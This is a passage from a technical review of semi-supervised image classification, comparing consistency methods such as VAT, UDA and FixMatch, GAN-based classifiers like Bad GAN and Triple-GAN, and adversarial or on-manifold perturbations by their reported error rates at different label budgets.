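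Xie and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. Link two images if one perturbation turns one into the other, and suppose that perturbations never change the true class. The images then fall into $k$ connected groups, and one label is enough to classify a whole group. If group $i$ contains a share $P_i$ of the images, the expected share of images in groups without any label, after drawing $m$ labels at random, is

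$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i (1-P_i)^m.$$

For equal groups this is $(1-1/k)^m$:

| Groups | 4,000 labels | 250 labels | 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one per class) | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 8% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 78% | 96% |

Perturbations that leave the images in 1,000 groups are nearly useless with 250 labels, but with 4,000 labels they work almost as well as perturbations that join each class into one group. The curves for VAT and its successors are similar, including the sudden drop in performance as labels become scarce.

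Xie and colleagues' proof treats equal groups as the worst case, which is wrong when labels are plentiful, because small groups can then go unlabelled for longer. But the share of images in groups without labels is still at most $k/(2.7m)$, so they are right that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $k$. A more serious limitation is that real images hardly ever lie within a small perturbation of each other. Labels spread between them mainly through the network's generalisation, which the theorem doesn't describe.

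The cleanest experiment on this point changes only the perturbation. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, UDA had an error of 10.94% when it used only crops and flips, 5.43% when it blanked out random patches, and 4.32% with RandAugment, a random mixture of 15 common image operations. In standard training on all 50,000 labels, the same three choices gave errors of 5.36%, 4.42% and 4.23%. Switching from crops and flips to RandAugment therefore reduced the error by 6.6 points with 4,000 labels, but by only 1.1 points with 50,000. With crops and flips, UDA was about as accurate as retuned VAT, which had an error of 11.05%, so UDA's other refinements seem to add little with 4,000 labels.

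This ablation doesn't include VAT's noise and has no results below 4,000 labels. At 250 labels, Xie and colleagues compare UDA's 5.43% error with VAT's 36.03% and attribute the difference essentially to the noise. But they took the VAT figure from *MixMatch*, and UDA's confidence threshold and sharpening may matter more when predictions are poor. In a similar test of FixMatch at 250 labels, with flips and small shifts in place of its heavy distortions, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%.

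Xie and colleagues also cut the number of unlabelled images from 50,000 to 5,000. With 250 labels, this raised UDA's error from 5.43% to 35.41%, about the same as VAT's. This increase fits the idea that labels spread through chains of similar images, which break when there are fewer images.

MixMatch shows a way to spread labels that doesn't depend on knowing which distortions are suitable. It uses only simple flips and crops, but it also blends pairs of images and trains the network to blend its predictions in the same proportion. Blending doesn't use any knowledge of what the images depict either, but it connects images that are far apart. In an ablation with 250 labels, removing blending raised the error from 11.80% to 39.11%, close to VAT's 36.03%. Removing the sharpening of predictions instead raised it to 27.83%. Both UDA and MixMatch train the network well outside a small ball around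 each image.

### The search and the kind of perturbation

VAT combines a worst-case search with pixel noise, so its failure could come from either. Miyato and colleagues tested the search by training the same networks with random noise of the same length instead. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 18.56% for random noise and 14.87% for worst-case noise. On MNIST, the corresponding errors were 1.58% and 1.27% with 1,000 labels, and 6.81% and 1.36% with 100. The search therefore helped much more on MNIST when labels were scarcer, which is evidence against it causing the failure.

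Suzuki and Sato extended the search to affine transformations, which are combinations of shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing described by six numbers. Their method looks for the worst such transformation and adds worst-case noise. The power-iteration step also works for any other transformation that varies smoothly with its parameters and has a setting that leaves the image unchanged. They also ran a version with random transformations and no search.

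| Perturbation of the unlabelled images | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None, labelled images only | 20.35% | 12.33% |
| Worst-case noise (VAT) | 13.68% | 5.32% |
| Random affine transformation and noise | 12.71% | 6.06% |
| Worst-case affine transformation and noise | 11.70% | 3.10% |
| Worst-case colour weighting and noise | 14.33% | 5.19% |
| Worst-case movement of each pixel, and noise | 14.27% | 4.93% |

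On both data sets, searching for the worst affine transformation beat choosing one at random. The difference was three points on SVHN but only one on CIFAR-10, where the random version varied by 0.8 points between runs. The random version also used the settings chosen for the search, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Moving each pixel separately allows far more changes than an affine transformation, but on CIFAR-10 it performed slightly worse than noise alone. It can break up an object's shape, whereas affine transformations keep straight lines straight and so usually leave the true class recognisable. A worst-case search works well with a well-chosen set of perturbations, but it also finds any unsuitable ones in the set.

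With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, training with worst-case affine transformations and noise gave an error of 36.31%, compared with 51.12% for VAT. The method with transformations also increased the perturbation budget gradually during training, so the gap may not be due to the transformations alone, although Suzuki and Sato read it as clear evidence for transformations over noise. They tested VAT with a gradually increasing budget only at 4,000 labels, where the change lowered its error from 13.68% to 13.26%. They report no results for random transformations at 250 labels, so it is unknown how much searching for the worst case helped there. The retuned VAT in *MixMatch* reached 36.03% with noise alone, slightly better than the transformations.

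The evidence is stronger on SVHN, where the transformations more than halved VAT's error with 250 labels, from 7.24% to 3.30%, below MixMatch's 3.78%. Small shifts and rotations may cover most of the variation in images of house numbers, but far less of the variation in images of dogs. Xie and colleagues found that UDA's error on CIFAR-10 fell steadily as they allowed more kinds of transformation, so six affine parameters are probably too few for photographs.

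### Choosing the budget without spare labels

VAT's results also depend on $\epsilon$, and choosing it takes labelled images. For small $\epsilon$, the strength of the penalty grows with $\epsilon^2$, as the formula for two classes shows. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues found that the best value was so large that it left the perturbed images "on the verge of total corruption". In Suzuki and Sato's experiment with 4,000 labels, raising $\epsilon$ from 6 to 10 increased the error from 13.68% to 14.31%.

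Someone with 250 labels could not detect such a difference or reliably choose when to stop adversarial training. Oliver and colleagues calculate that nearly 20,000 validation images would guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error estimate within one percentage point of the true value. Comparing two settings on the same images reduces the noise, but when Oliver and colleagues compared methods this way on SVHN, 100 validation images were still too few to tell the methods apart.

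This problem only partly affects the published results, because the experimenters had thousands of labelled images for validation. VAT's error still rose steeply, so a shortage of validation labels can't be the main cause. Poor settings may still explain part of the increase. Suzuki and Sato used settings tuned at 4,000 labels for experiments with 250, and their error was 15 points higher than in *MixMatch*, although the two experiments also differed in how they averaged and regularised the network's weights. FixMatch is much less affected, because the same settings work across CIFAR-10, SVHN and nearly all label budgets.

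### Starting from a better network

All the results above are for networks that start from random weights. A network pretrained on other labelled images may need neither VAT nor unlabelled data. Oliver and colleagues pretrained their network on a small-image version of ImageNet, then trained it on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09%, one percentage point lower than with VAT and entropy minimisation. Removing the ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10 raised the error to 12.91%. The same approach gave no convincing results on SVHN, whose house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs.

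VAT does comparatively well in the later *Do not trust what you trust* (2024), which lists errors on CIFAR-100 at two label budgets. At the smaller budget, the error is 28.80% for UDA, 31.49% for VAT, 35.47% for Mean Teacher and 37.68% for MixMatch. At the larger one, it is 19.00% for UDA, 21.34% for VAT, 26.03% for Mean Teacher and 26.84% for MixMatch. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which started from random weights, VAT still had an error of 32.14% on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, and MixMatch had a lower error at every budget. The networks in the 2024 comparison were therefore probably much stronger at the start of training. If a network already represents images of the same class in similar ways, a small perturbation may be enough to spread a label from one image to the next.

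## GAN-based classifiers as labels become scarce

VAT trains a classifier on slightly altered copies of real images. A GAN-based classifier also trains on new images, which a second network, the generator, makes from random numbers. These images can lie far from any real one, so they could help the classifier locate gaps between classes that VAT's small perturbations don't reach. Accuracy with five or ten labels per class has ranged from little better than guessing to about 99%, and the number of labels explains only part of that range.

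### One network with two tasks

Odena (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks*, and Salimans and colleagues, in work from the same year, added one output to an ordinary classifier. Besides the $K$ real classes, the network can answer "generated". Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, analyse the version by Salimans and colleagues, in which the network maximises

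$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\log P(y \mid x,\, y \le K)}_{\text{labelled images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\log P(y \le K \mid x)}_{\text{unlabelled images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z}\log P(K+1 \mid G(z))}_{\text{generated images}}.$$

$G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from the random numbers $z$. The classifier is trained to assign labelled images to their own class, unlabelled images to any of the real classes, and generated images to the extra class.

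In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to make images that the other network takes for real. Salimans and colleagues got better classifiers with a weaker goal, feature matching:

$$\min_G \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{x} f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z} f(G(z)) \Big\|_2^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activity of one layer of the classifying network. Only the averages over many images have to agree, so a single generated image can look quite unrealistic.

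Unlabelled images carry very little information about classes in this objective. Let $r$ be the probability that the network gives to an image being real, and $q_k$ the probability of class $k$ if it is real. Differentiating the term for unlabelled images shows that training raises the score of class $k$ at the rate $q_k(1-r)$. Suppose an unlabelled picture of a cat has $r = 0.8$, and the network gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10%. Training raises the score for "dog" at a rate of 0.18 and the score for "cat" at 0.02, and both rates are twenty times smaller when $r$ reaches 0.99. With a label, training would raise the score for "cat" at a rate of 0.9 and lower the score for "dog" just as fast. An unlabelled image therefore weakly reinforces the current prediction, whether or not it is correct. If unlabelled and generated images improve classification, they must do so indirectly, by changing the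 features or the class boundaries.

### Why unrealistic images can help

Dai and colleagues prove that a perfect generator would be useless for semi-supervised classification. If generated images had exactly the same distribution as real ones, the network would do best by giving every image a 50% chance of being real. Any classifier that fits the labelled images, however badly it does on new ones, can be adjusted to do this. Adding the same amount to all its class scores for an image leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and the right amount sets the chance of being real to 50%. The adjusted classifier is optimal for the whole objective, so the objective doesn't rule out any of the bad solutions that training on the labels alone could reach, although gradient descent might still avoid them.

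A generator that fills the gaps between classes is much more useful. The second theorem of Dai and colleagues concerns the feature space, where each class has a dense region containing most of its images. It assumes that:

- the dense regions of different classes are separate, with gaps between them;
- generated images fill the gaps;
- the network classifies the labelled images correctly, gives every unlabelled image a positive score for at least one class, and gives generated images only negative class scores;
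- each dense region contains at least one labelled image.

The network then classifies every image in the dense regions correctly. Suppose instead that it classified an image in the cat region as a dog. The dog score would be positive for that image, as it is for any labelled dog. Because the scores are linear in the features, the dog score would also be positive all along the line in feature space between that image and a labelled dog. But the line crosses a gap full of generated images, where no class score is positive, so the network cannot make this mistake.

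The last assumption is less likely to hold when there are few labels. If someone draws 20 labelled images at random from ten equally common classes, an average of 1.2 classes get no label. Experimenters usually prevent this by drawing the same number from each class, and then even one label per class could satisfy the theorem. However, the network has to learn the features, and if a class consists of two dissimilar groups of images, the objective doesn't prevent the network from placing the group without a label in another class's region. The dense regions would then overlap, and the first assumption would fail too.

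When the groups are well separated, very few labels can be enough. In *Generate more than one child in your co-evolutionary semi-supervised learning GAN*, Sedeño, Toutouh and Chicano (2025) tested small networks on two-dimensional points with one label per class. They trained populations of generators and classifiers against each other and kept the best. On ten well-separated clusters, the median accuracy was 99.7% with longer training rounds, though the worst run reached only 70.9%. On overlapping clusters, the median was 83.0%, compared with 88.9% for a classifier trained on every label.

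Dai and colleagues found that feature matching only partly fills the gaps. Some generated images fall inside the dense regions, and the generator can collapse, producing a few near-identical images and leaving most gaps empty. Their method, which later papers call Bad GAN, adds a term that makes the generated images more varied and, on MNIST, another that penalises images too typical of the real data. Compared with feature matching, it lowered the error from 6.83% to 4.25% with 1,000 SVHN labels and from 16.14% to 14.41% with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the 14.87% they list for VAT with the same small network. With 100 MNIST labels, errors on the 10,000 test images fell from 85 to 79.5, which is within the variation between runs.

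The theorem requires every unlabelled image to have a positive score for some class. Dai and colleagues tried to enforce this with entropy minimisation, the penalty on unconfident predictions that Miyato and colleagues combined with VAT. It helped on SVHN but raised the CIFAR-10 error from 14.41% to 15.82%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the network became confident in wrong predictions early in training and could not recover. If so, the problem should grow as labels become scarcer.

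### A separate classifier

Using one network both to classify images and to detect generated ones creates a conflict. If the generator makes a convincing cat, the network should label it "generated", but what it has learned about cats favours the label "cat". *Triple Generative Adversarial Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments by Salimans and colleagues as evidence. In those experiments, feature matching produced accurate classifiers but poor images, while another generator loss did the reverse.

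Triple-GAN, which the same group first presented in *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), splits the work among three networks. The classifier $C$ assigns a label to a real image, and the generator $G$ makes an image for a given label. The discriminator $D$ sees pairs of an image and a label and learns to tell true pairs from those that $C$ and $G$ produce. With $p$, $p_c$ and $p_g$ for the distributions of true pairs and of pairs from $C$ and $G$, the objective is

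$$\min_{C,G}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\log D + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{p_c}\log(1-D) + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{p_g}\log(1-D) + R_C + \alpha R_G.$$

The term $R_C$ is the classifier's ordinary loss on labelled images. The term $R_G$ is its loss on generated images, treating the label given to the generator as the correct answer. Triple-GAN therefore trains the classifier on a generated image of a cat as an extra example of a cat, whereas Bad GAN trains it on generated images as examples of no class.

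The contest alone guarantees only that the distribution of true pairs is an even mixture of the classifier's and the generator's distributions, $p = \tfrac12 p_c + \tfrac12 p_g$, so the two networks' mistakes could cancel out. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that adding $R_C$ and $R_G$ leaves one equilibrium, in which all three distributions are equal. The proof uses averages over the whole distribution of labelled images. But with 20 labels, a classifier can make $R_C$ tiny by getting only those 20 images right, and the discriminator has only 20 true pairs to learn from.

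In practice, Triple-GAN compensates for this shortage with pseudo-labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning based on generative adversarial network*, explain that the classifier labels some of the unlabelled images, and the discriminator is then given these images and their labels as true pairs. They consider this a key to Triple-GAN's success. Pseudo-labelling also exposes Triple-GAN to confirmation bias, because the generator picks up the classifier's mistakes and the classifier then learns from the generator's images.

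*Semi-supervised Learning using Adversarial Training with Good and Bad Samples* (2019) describes a method that trains two generators together, one for realistic images and one for unrealistic images, so that the classifier gets both extra examples and images from the gaps between classes. "Adversarial training" in the title refers to training the classifier against the generators, not to training it for robustness.

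### Gains and losses at small label budgets

The earliest test found that a GAN helped most when labels were scarcest. Odena trained one network with a generator and, as a baseline, the same network with a generator that never learned. These are the accuracies on MNIST:

| Labelled images | Baseline | With generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| 50 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
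| 25 | 75.0% | 80.2% |

Odena concluded that the advantage grows in proportion to the reduction in training data, but the gain was smaller at 50 labels than at 100, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. The algorithm draws only labelled images for the real half of each batch, so the experiment measures the effect of the generator, not of unlabelled data.

Li, Li and colleagues compared Bad GAN and Triple-GAN using the same classifier and generator designs for both. The table gives accuracies.

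| Data set and labels | Bad GAN | Triple-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20 | 68.12% | 95.93% with hand-picked labels, 76.78% with random ones |
| MNIST, 50 | 96.24% | 98.68% |
| MNIST, 100 | 99.17% | 99.07% |
| SVHN, 500 | 94.21% | 94.67% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 95.32% | 95.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 77.58% | 81.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 81.36% | 81.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 82.89% | 82.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8,000 | 85.47% | 85.37% |

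Triple-GAN and Bad GAN are nearly equal with plenty of labels, and Triple-GAN is ahead when there are few. Its 28-point lead at 20 MNIST labels is misleading, because the experimenters chose representative digits by hand for Triple-GAN and don't mark Bad GAN's result as using such a selection. With randomly chosen digits, Triple-GAN led by about nine points, and its accuracy varied by 6.5 points over only three runs.

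Bad GAN's error rose from 4% with 50 labels to 32% with 20, which is about what one would expect if some styles of handwritten digit had no labelled examples. Suppose each digit comes in two equally common styles, and the classifier gets every image of an unlabelled style wrong. With two random labels per digit, both fall in the same style half the time, so the expected error is 25%. With five per digit it is 3%, and with ten it is 0.1%, compared with Bad GAN's 0.8%. Real handwriting is more complicated, but the calculation shows how a method can look reliable with five labels per class and fail with two.

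In this example, accuracy at 20 labels would vary by about eight points from one draw of labels to the next, but Bad GAN's varied by only 0.6 over ten runs. The runs may have shared one set of labelled digits, in which case the 68% figure applies to only one draw.

The random draws also show how Triple-GAN fails. In one poor run, the labelled 4s happened to look like 9s, so the generator produced many 9s when given the label 4. The classifier then trained on those 9s as 4s. Because Triple-GAN treats generated images as labelled examples, two or three untypical labelled images can lead to any number of wrongly labelled ones. Li, Li and colleagues kept generated images out of the classifier's training for the first 200 epochs, until the generator was more reliable, but this delay can't help if the generator has learned the wrong digit.

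Larger budgets give a better picture of what generated images can add. Li, Xu and colleagues built a second version of Triple-GAN around Mean Teacher and compared it with Mean Teacher alone. These are error rates with ordinary shifts and flips of the training images:

| Data set and labels | Classifier | Mean Teacher | Triple-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 13 layers | 25.14% | 15.00% |
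| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 13 layers | 18.05% | 11.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13 layers | 13.18% | 10.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 26 layers | 9.64% | 8.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 26 layers | 6.61% | 6.54% |
| SVHN, 250 | 13 layers | 4.89% | 3.48% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 13 layers | 4.48% | 3.45% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain was again largest with the fewest labels. That gain is somewhat inflated, because Mean Teacher's error at 1,000 labels was higher in this rerun than the published 21.55%. With the stronger 26-layer classifier, most of the gain disappeared, and at 4,000 labels there was no measurable gain. Li, Xu and colleagues infer that their generator could not help a classifier whose error was already only 6.61%.

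Triple-GAN's improvement came from training the classifier on generated images. Without that loss, but with the classifier still trained against the discriminator, the error at 4,000 labels was 13.68%, slightly worse than Mean Teacher alone. The generator depends on unlabelled data. Without unlabelled images, Triple-GAN lowered the error at 4,000 labels only from 18.10% to 17.34%, and the generated images were much worse.

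Li, Xu and colleagues mention FixMatch as concurrent work but don't compare Triple-GAN with it, so a comparison has to rely on separate experiments with different networks. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, FixMatch had an error of 4.26%, against 6.54% for the best Triple-GAN and 14.41% for Bad GAN. With 250 labels, FixMatch's error was 5.07%, still well below Triple-GAN's 8.41% with 1,000. Some of this difference must come from FixMatch's strong distortions, which Triple-GAN didn't use. GAN-based classifiers are not behind on every data set, since Triple-GAN's error on SVHN with 250 labels was 3.48%, slightly lower than MixMatch's 3.78%. None of these GAN experiments on CIFAR-10 used fewer than 1,000 labels (100 per class), so they don't show how the methods would perform with 40 or 250.

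### Failed training

On MNIST with 100 labels, accuracy depends heavily on the particular GAN. Bad GAN and Triple-GAN both reached about 99%, and Odena's network reached 92.8%. The standard GAN-based classifier that Sedeño and colleagues used for comparison had a median accuracy of 85.7% over 30 runs, with a range of 75.1% to 87.9%. Even its best run was below the 89.5% of Odena's baseline, which was trained without unlabelled images or a working generator. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a method trained on tens of thousands of extra images should not do worse than one trained without them.

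The generator's goal may be part of the reason. Sedeño and colleagues trained it to make images that pass for real instead of matching features, and the theory of Dai and colleagues predicts that realistic images help the classifier less. Training several pairs of networks and keeping the best raised the median to 88.3%. With 100 labels per class, this procedure added only 0.6 points to 95.0%. It uses two or three times as much training. The experiment has no baseline without a GAN, so we can't tell from it whether the standard version was helping.

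The worst results come from medical images. In *SPARSE Data, Rich Results*, Manni, Lauretti and colleagues (2025) introduced SPARSE, a GAN-based method that alters real unlabelled images instead of making new ones from random numbers. They compared it with six earlier GAN-based methods on eleven data sets, including blood cells, chest X-rays and skin lesions. The table gives average accuracies for some of the methods. SGAN is Odena's method, and the SPARSE row shows the stronger version of SPARSE, which combines two networks' predictions.

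| Method | 5 labels per class | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGAN | 25.80% | 25.96% | 24.92% | 27.28% |
| EC-GAN | 35.09% | 34.66% | 34.29% | 47.41% |
| MatchGAN | 39.88% | 48.73% | 51.90% | 54.15% |
| Triple-GAN | 64.23% | 68.79% | 71.40% | 76.25% |
| SPARSE | 66.22% | 70.95% | 75.71% | 78.28% |

With five labels per class, SGAN's 25.80% accuracy was only slightly above the 23.0% that random guessing would average, given that three of the data sets have two classes, one has four, and the others have between seven and eleven. SGAN was still close to chance with 50 labels per class. If scarce labels were the cause, ten times as many should have helped, as they did for Triple-GAN.

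Results on individual data sets also suggest that training failed. On TissueMNIST, which shows kidney cells in eight classes, SGAN had an accuracy of 5.2% at all four label budgets, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. The network most likely assigned every image to the same rare class. MatchGAN had an accuracy of 30.2% at all four budgets, which suggests that it also assigned every image to one class, but a more common one.

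Manni and colleagues attribute SGAN's poor results to the conflict between its two tasks. The conflict may contribute, but EC-GAN, which has a separate classifier, reached only 35% with five labels per class. Odena's experiments show that a network doing both tasks can learn from 25 digits. Manni and colleagues trained all the methods with the same untuned settings, which they regard as the fairest comparison. However, GANs are unusually sensitive to settings, and the team chose these while testing its own method, SPARSE. Even so, SPARSE's lead over Triple-GAN was not statistically significant at either 5 or 50 labels per class.

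The study has no comparison with FixMatch. The closest it has to a baseline without unlabelled images is SPARSE with its unsupervised phase switched off. With five labels per class, this version had an accuracy of 66.0% on the validation images, compared with 74.5% for the full method. These figures aren't directly comparable with the table because SPARSE scored lower on the test images. Still, ordinary supervised learning from five labels per class was clearly possible, and SGAN's training somehow prevented it.

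Batch size, the number of images used in each update, is one setting that can cause such trouble. Li, Li and colleagues found that Bad GAN did best with batches of 100 on both MNIST and SVHN. They argue that small batches make the averages in feature matching too noisy, while large batches make the match so easy that the generator collapses to a few images and leaves gaps between classes unfilled. Triple-GAN did better with large batches. With small ones, its generated images matched their labels so poorly that training on them made the classifier worse.

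### Adding adversarial examples

None of the GAN-based classifiers described so far trained for robustness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability*, combined the two in a method called PUAT. It adds a fourth network, an attacker, to a version of Triple-GAN:

1. The generator makes an image $G(z, y)$ from random numbers $z$ and a class $y$.
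2. The attacker replaces $z$ with other numbers $z_a$, chosen to raise the classifier's loss.
3. The generator makes a second image, $G(z_a, y)$, and the classifier trains on it with the label $y$.
4. The classifier also trains on the labelled images and, with Mean Teacher's consistency loss, on the unlabelled ones.

PUAT counts an image as adversarial if it could plausibly belong to class $y$ but the classifier gets it wrong, and it sets no perturbation budget. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labelled data and a generator that matches the real distribution, the same classifier minimises both the standard and the adversarial loss. They conclude that robustness need not reduce standard accuracy.

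The theorem is consistent with the 19% cap of Tsipras and colleagues because the two concern different attacks. If adversarial images follow the distribution of real images, a classifier that is right on real images is also right on adversarial ones. In their example, the attack reverses all the weak features, which produces inputs that rarely occur naturally. Robust accuracy under a pixel budget covers such inputs.

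The guarantee for finite data weakens quickly as labels become scarce. Part of the guarantee limits the average probability that the classifier gives to wrong classes. If the classifier fits its labelled images perfectly and always gives the right class a probability of at least 0.7%, this limit is 22% with 4,000 labels and 70% with 40, at 95% confidence. Even these figures are optimistic, because the derivation treats the classifier as fixed before the labels were drawn, even though it was trained on them.

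An attacker could also worsen Triple-GAN's problem with wrongly labelled images. Suppose the generator draws the wrong class 2% of the time, and the classifier errs on 10% of the correctly drawn images but correctly identifies the class shown in the rest. Then 17% of the images whose label and prediction disagree have a wrong label. If the classifier's error falls to 2%, that share rises to about half. An attacker that looks for disagreement would therefore find wrongly labelled images more often as the classifier improved. With few labels, the generator would probably draw the wrong class more often.

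In their 2025 paper on contrastive adversarial training, Zhang, Wu and Yang tested PUAT alongside robust self-training and Mean Teacher. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Data set and labels | Mean Teacher, not robust | Robust self-training | PUAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 87.97%, 0.00% | 73.22%, 42.94% | 81.88%, 44.46% |
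| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 66.76%, 0.01% | 47.54%, 16.56% | 50.21%, 17.41% |
| ImageNet subset, 10,000 | 45.45%, 0.00% | 28.64%, 3.68% | 25.63%, 5.31% |

On CIFAR-10, PUAT's standard accuracy was nearly nine points higher than that of robust self-training, and its robustness was slightly better. The GAN may not explain the whole gain, because PUAT also learns from unlabelled images through Mean Teacher, while the model that produced the pseudo-labels in this version of robust self-training learned only from labelled images. In the same paper, Zhang, Wu and Yang switched from such a model to Mean Teacher to produce the pseudo-labels for their own GAN-free method, and its standard accuracy rose from 76.65% to 80.93%. On the ImageNet subset, PUAT had lower standard accuracy than robust self-training.

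PUAT was six points less accurate than Mean Teacher on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Mean Teacher has no GAN, so this difference doesn't measure how much accuracy a GAN-based classifier loses when it is trained to be robust. Measuring that would require training the same GAN-based classifier with and without the attacker, at several label budgets. Zhang, Wu and Yang didn't run PUAT without its attacker, and their smallest budget was 4,000 labels. They also mention an earlier method that makes adversarial examples with a GAN, but they didn't test it.

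None of these experiments isolates the effect of adversarial examples on a GAN-based classifier with few labels. The low accuracies at small label counts, from Bad GAN's 68% on MNIST to SGAN's 26% on medical images, all come from classifiers that never trained on adversarial examples. They are evidence about generators and unstable training, so they do not support the claim that robustness reduces accuracy when labels are scarce.

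## Adversarial perturbations that improve ordinary accuracy

Worst-case perturbations sometimes raise standard accuracy, and these cases are exceptions to any general claim that such perturbations do harm. Examples include adversarial training on small subsets of MNIST and Suzuki and Sato's worst-case affine transformations. Other researchers improved accuracy by changing the directions in which images could be perturbed, how the network normalised perturbed images, or when in training it used them.

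### Perturbations along the image manifold

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Researchers often assume that real images lie on or near a thin surface in pixel space, called the image manifold. Moving along this surface changes a meaningful feature of the image, such as the slant of a letter. An on-manifold perturbation stays on the surface, and an off-manifold one leaves it.

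Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the two kinds separately. They made a data set, FONTS, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, so they knew exactly which images were possible. After an ordinary pixel attack, the possible image nearest to the altered one was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, attacks confined to an estimated manifold made visually meaningful changes and had to change an image much more than attacks kept off it.

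To build on-manifold perturbations for real images, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model for each class. Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, and its decoder turns such a list back into an image. The attack changes the numbers instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta, \mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta), y\big), \qquad z = \mathrm{enc}(x).$$

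They let each number change by up to $\eta = 0.3$ and trained the classifier on the decoded image with the original label. Because each generative model covers only one class, the decoded image should still belong to that class. Typical perturbations removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues then trained the same small network on between 250 and 40,000 images, changing only the kind of perturbation. On FONTS, on-manifold training significantly lowered standard error, especially when there were few images. Ordinary adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of standard training. They attribute the difference to what the network has to learn. A successful on-manifold attack finds an image that could occur in the test set but that the classifier gets wrong, so training on it is like adding a difficult labelled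 image. Off-manifold attacks add seemingly random noise patterns that the network must learn in addition to the task.

The benefit depended on the quality of the generative model. It was smaller on handwritten characters than on FONTS, and it faded on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and face photographs. Replacing the generative model with a worst-case search over shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the benefit on the characters and the clothing. The generative approach is also hard to use with few labels, because training a model for each class requires many images already sorted by class. The gain at 250 images therefore didn't come from 250 labels alone.

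Stutz and colleagues also use the manifold to dispute Tsipras and colleagues' argument that robustness must reduce accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a typical attacked input from class $+1$ is about 3.5 million times more likely to come from class $-1$ than from class $+1$, even allowing for the strong feature. Stutz and colleagues don't count this as an adversarial example because they define the true class as the most likely one given the input, whereas Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label. The 19% cap still holds mathematically, but whether it describes a real loss of accuracy from robustness depends on which definition suits images.

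On-manifold adversarial training does not give ordinary robustness. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested on-manifold and ordinary adversarial training on images that lay exactly on a known manifold, and neither defended against the other kind of attack. Training on both kinds of perturbation together improved generalisation and robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) likewise concludes that ordinary adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones.

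More recent work tries to keep ordinary robustness while avoiding the most unrealistic directions. In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024, revised April 2026), Yi, Lai and Li measured the angle between pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 and the estimated manifold. It averaged 74° and ranged from 57° to 81°, where 90° is perpendicular to the manifold. In each batch, they perturb only the half of the images whose perturbations move furthest along the manifold, and train on the other half unmodified. They report higher standard accuracy with no loss of robustness. This fits Stutz and colleagues' explanation, but leaving any half of the images unmodified could raise standard accuracy. A comparison with a randomly chosen half is needed to show how much the direction matters.

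### Tangent and normal directions with few labels

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, applied the same distinction to VAT. They pointed out that VAT trains a classifier to be equally stable in every direction, even though a CIFAR-10 image's nearest neighbour from another class is often about as close as its nearest neighbour from its own. A large perturbation might therefore be safe along the manifold but not across it.

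Their method first trains a generative model on images without using their labels. Small changes to the model's input numbers $z$ move the decoded image in certain directions, which together form the tangent space $T_x$. With $D(x,r)$ for the change in prediction when $x$ moves by $r$, the method replaces VAT's single penalty with two:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon_1,\; r \in T_x} D(x,r) \;+\; \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon_2,\; r \perp r_\parallel} D(x,r).$$

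Here $r_\parallel$ is the worst tangent perturbation, found by the first search. The second search is for a normal perturbation, which should be perpendicular to the whole tangent space. Enforcing this takes a lot of computation, so Yu and colleagues only push the perturbation towards being perpendicular to $r_\parallel$, and it may still contain some movement along the manifold.

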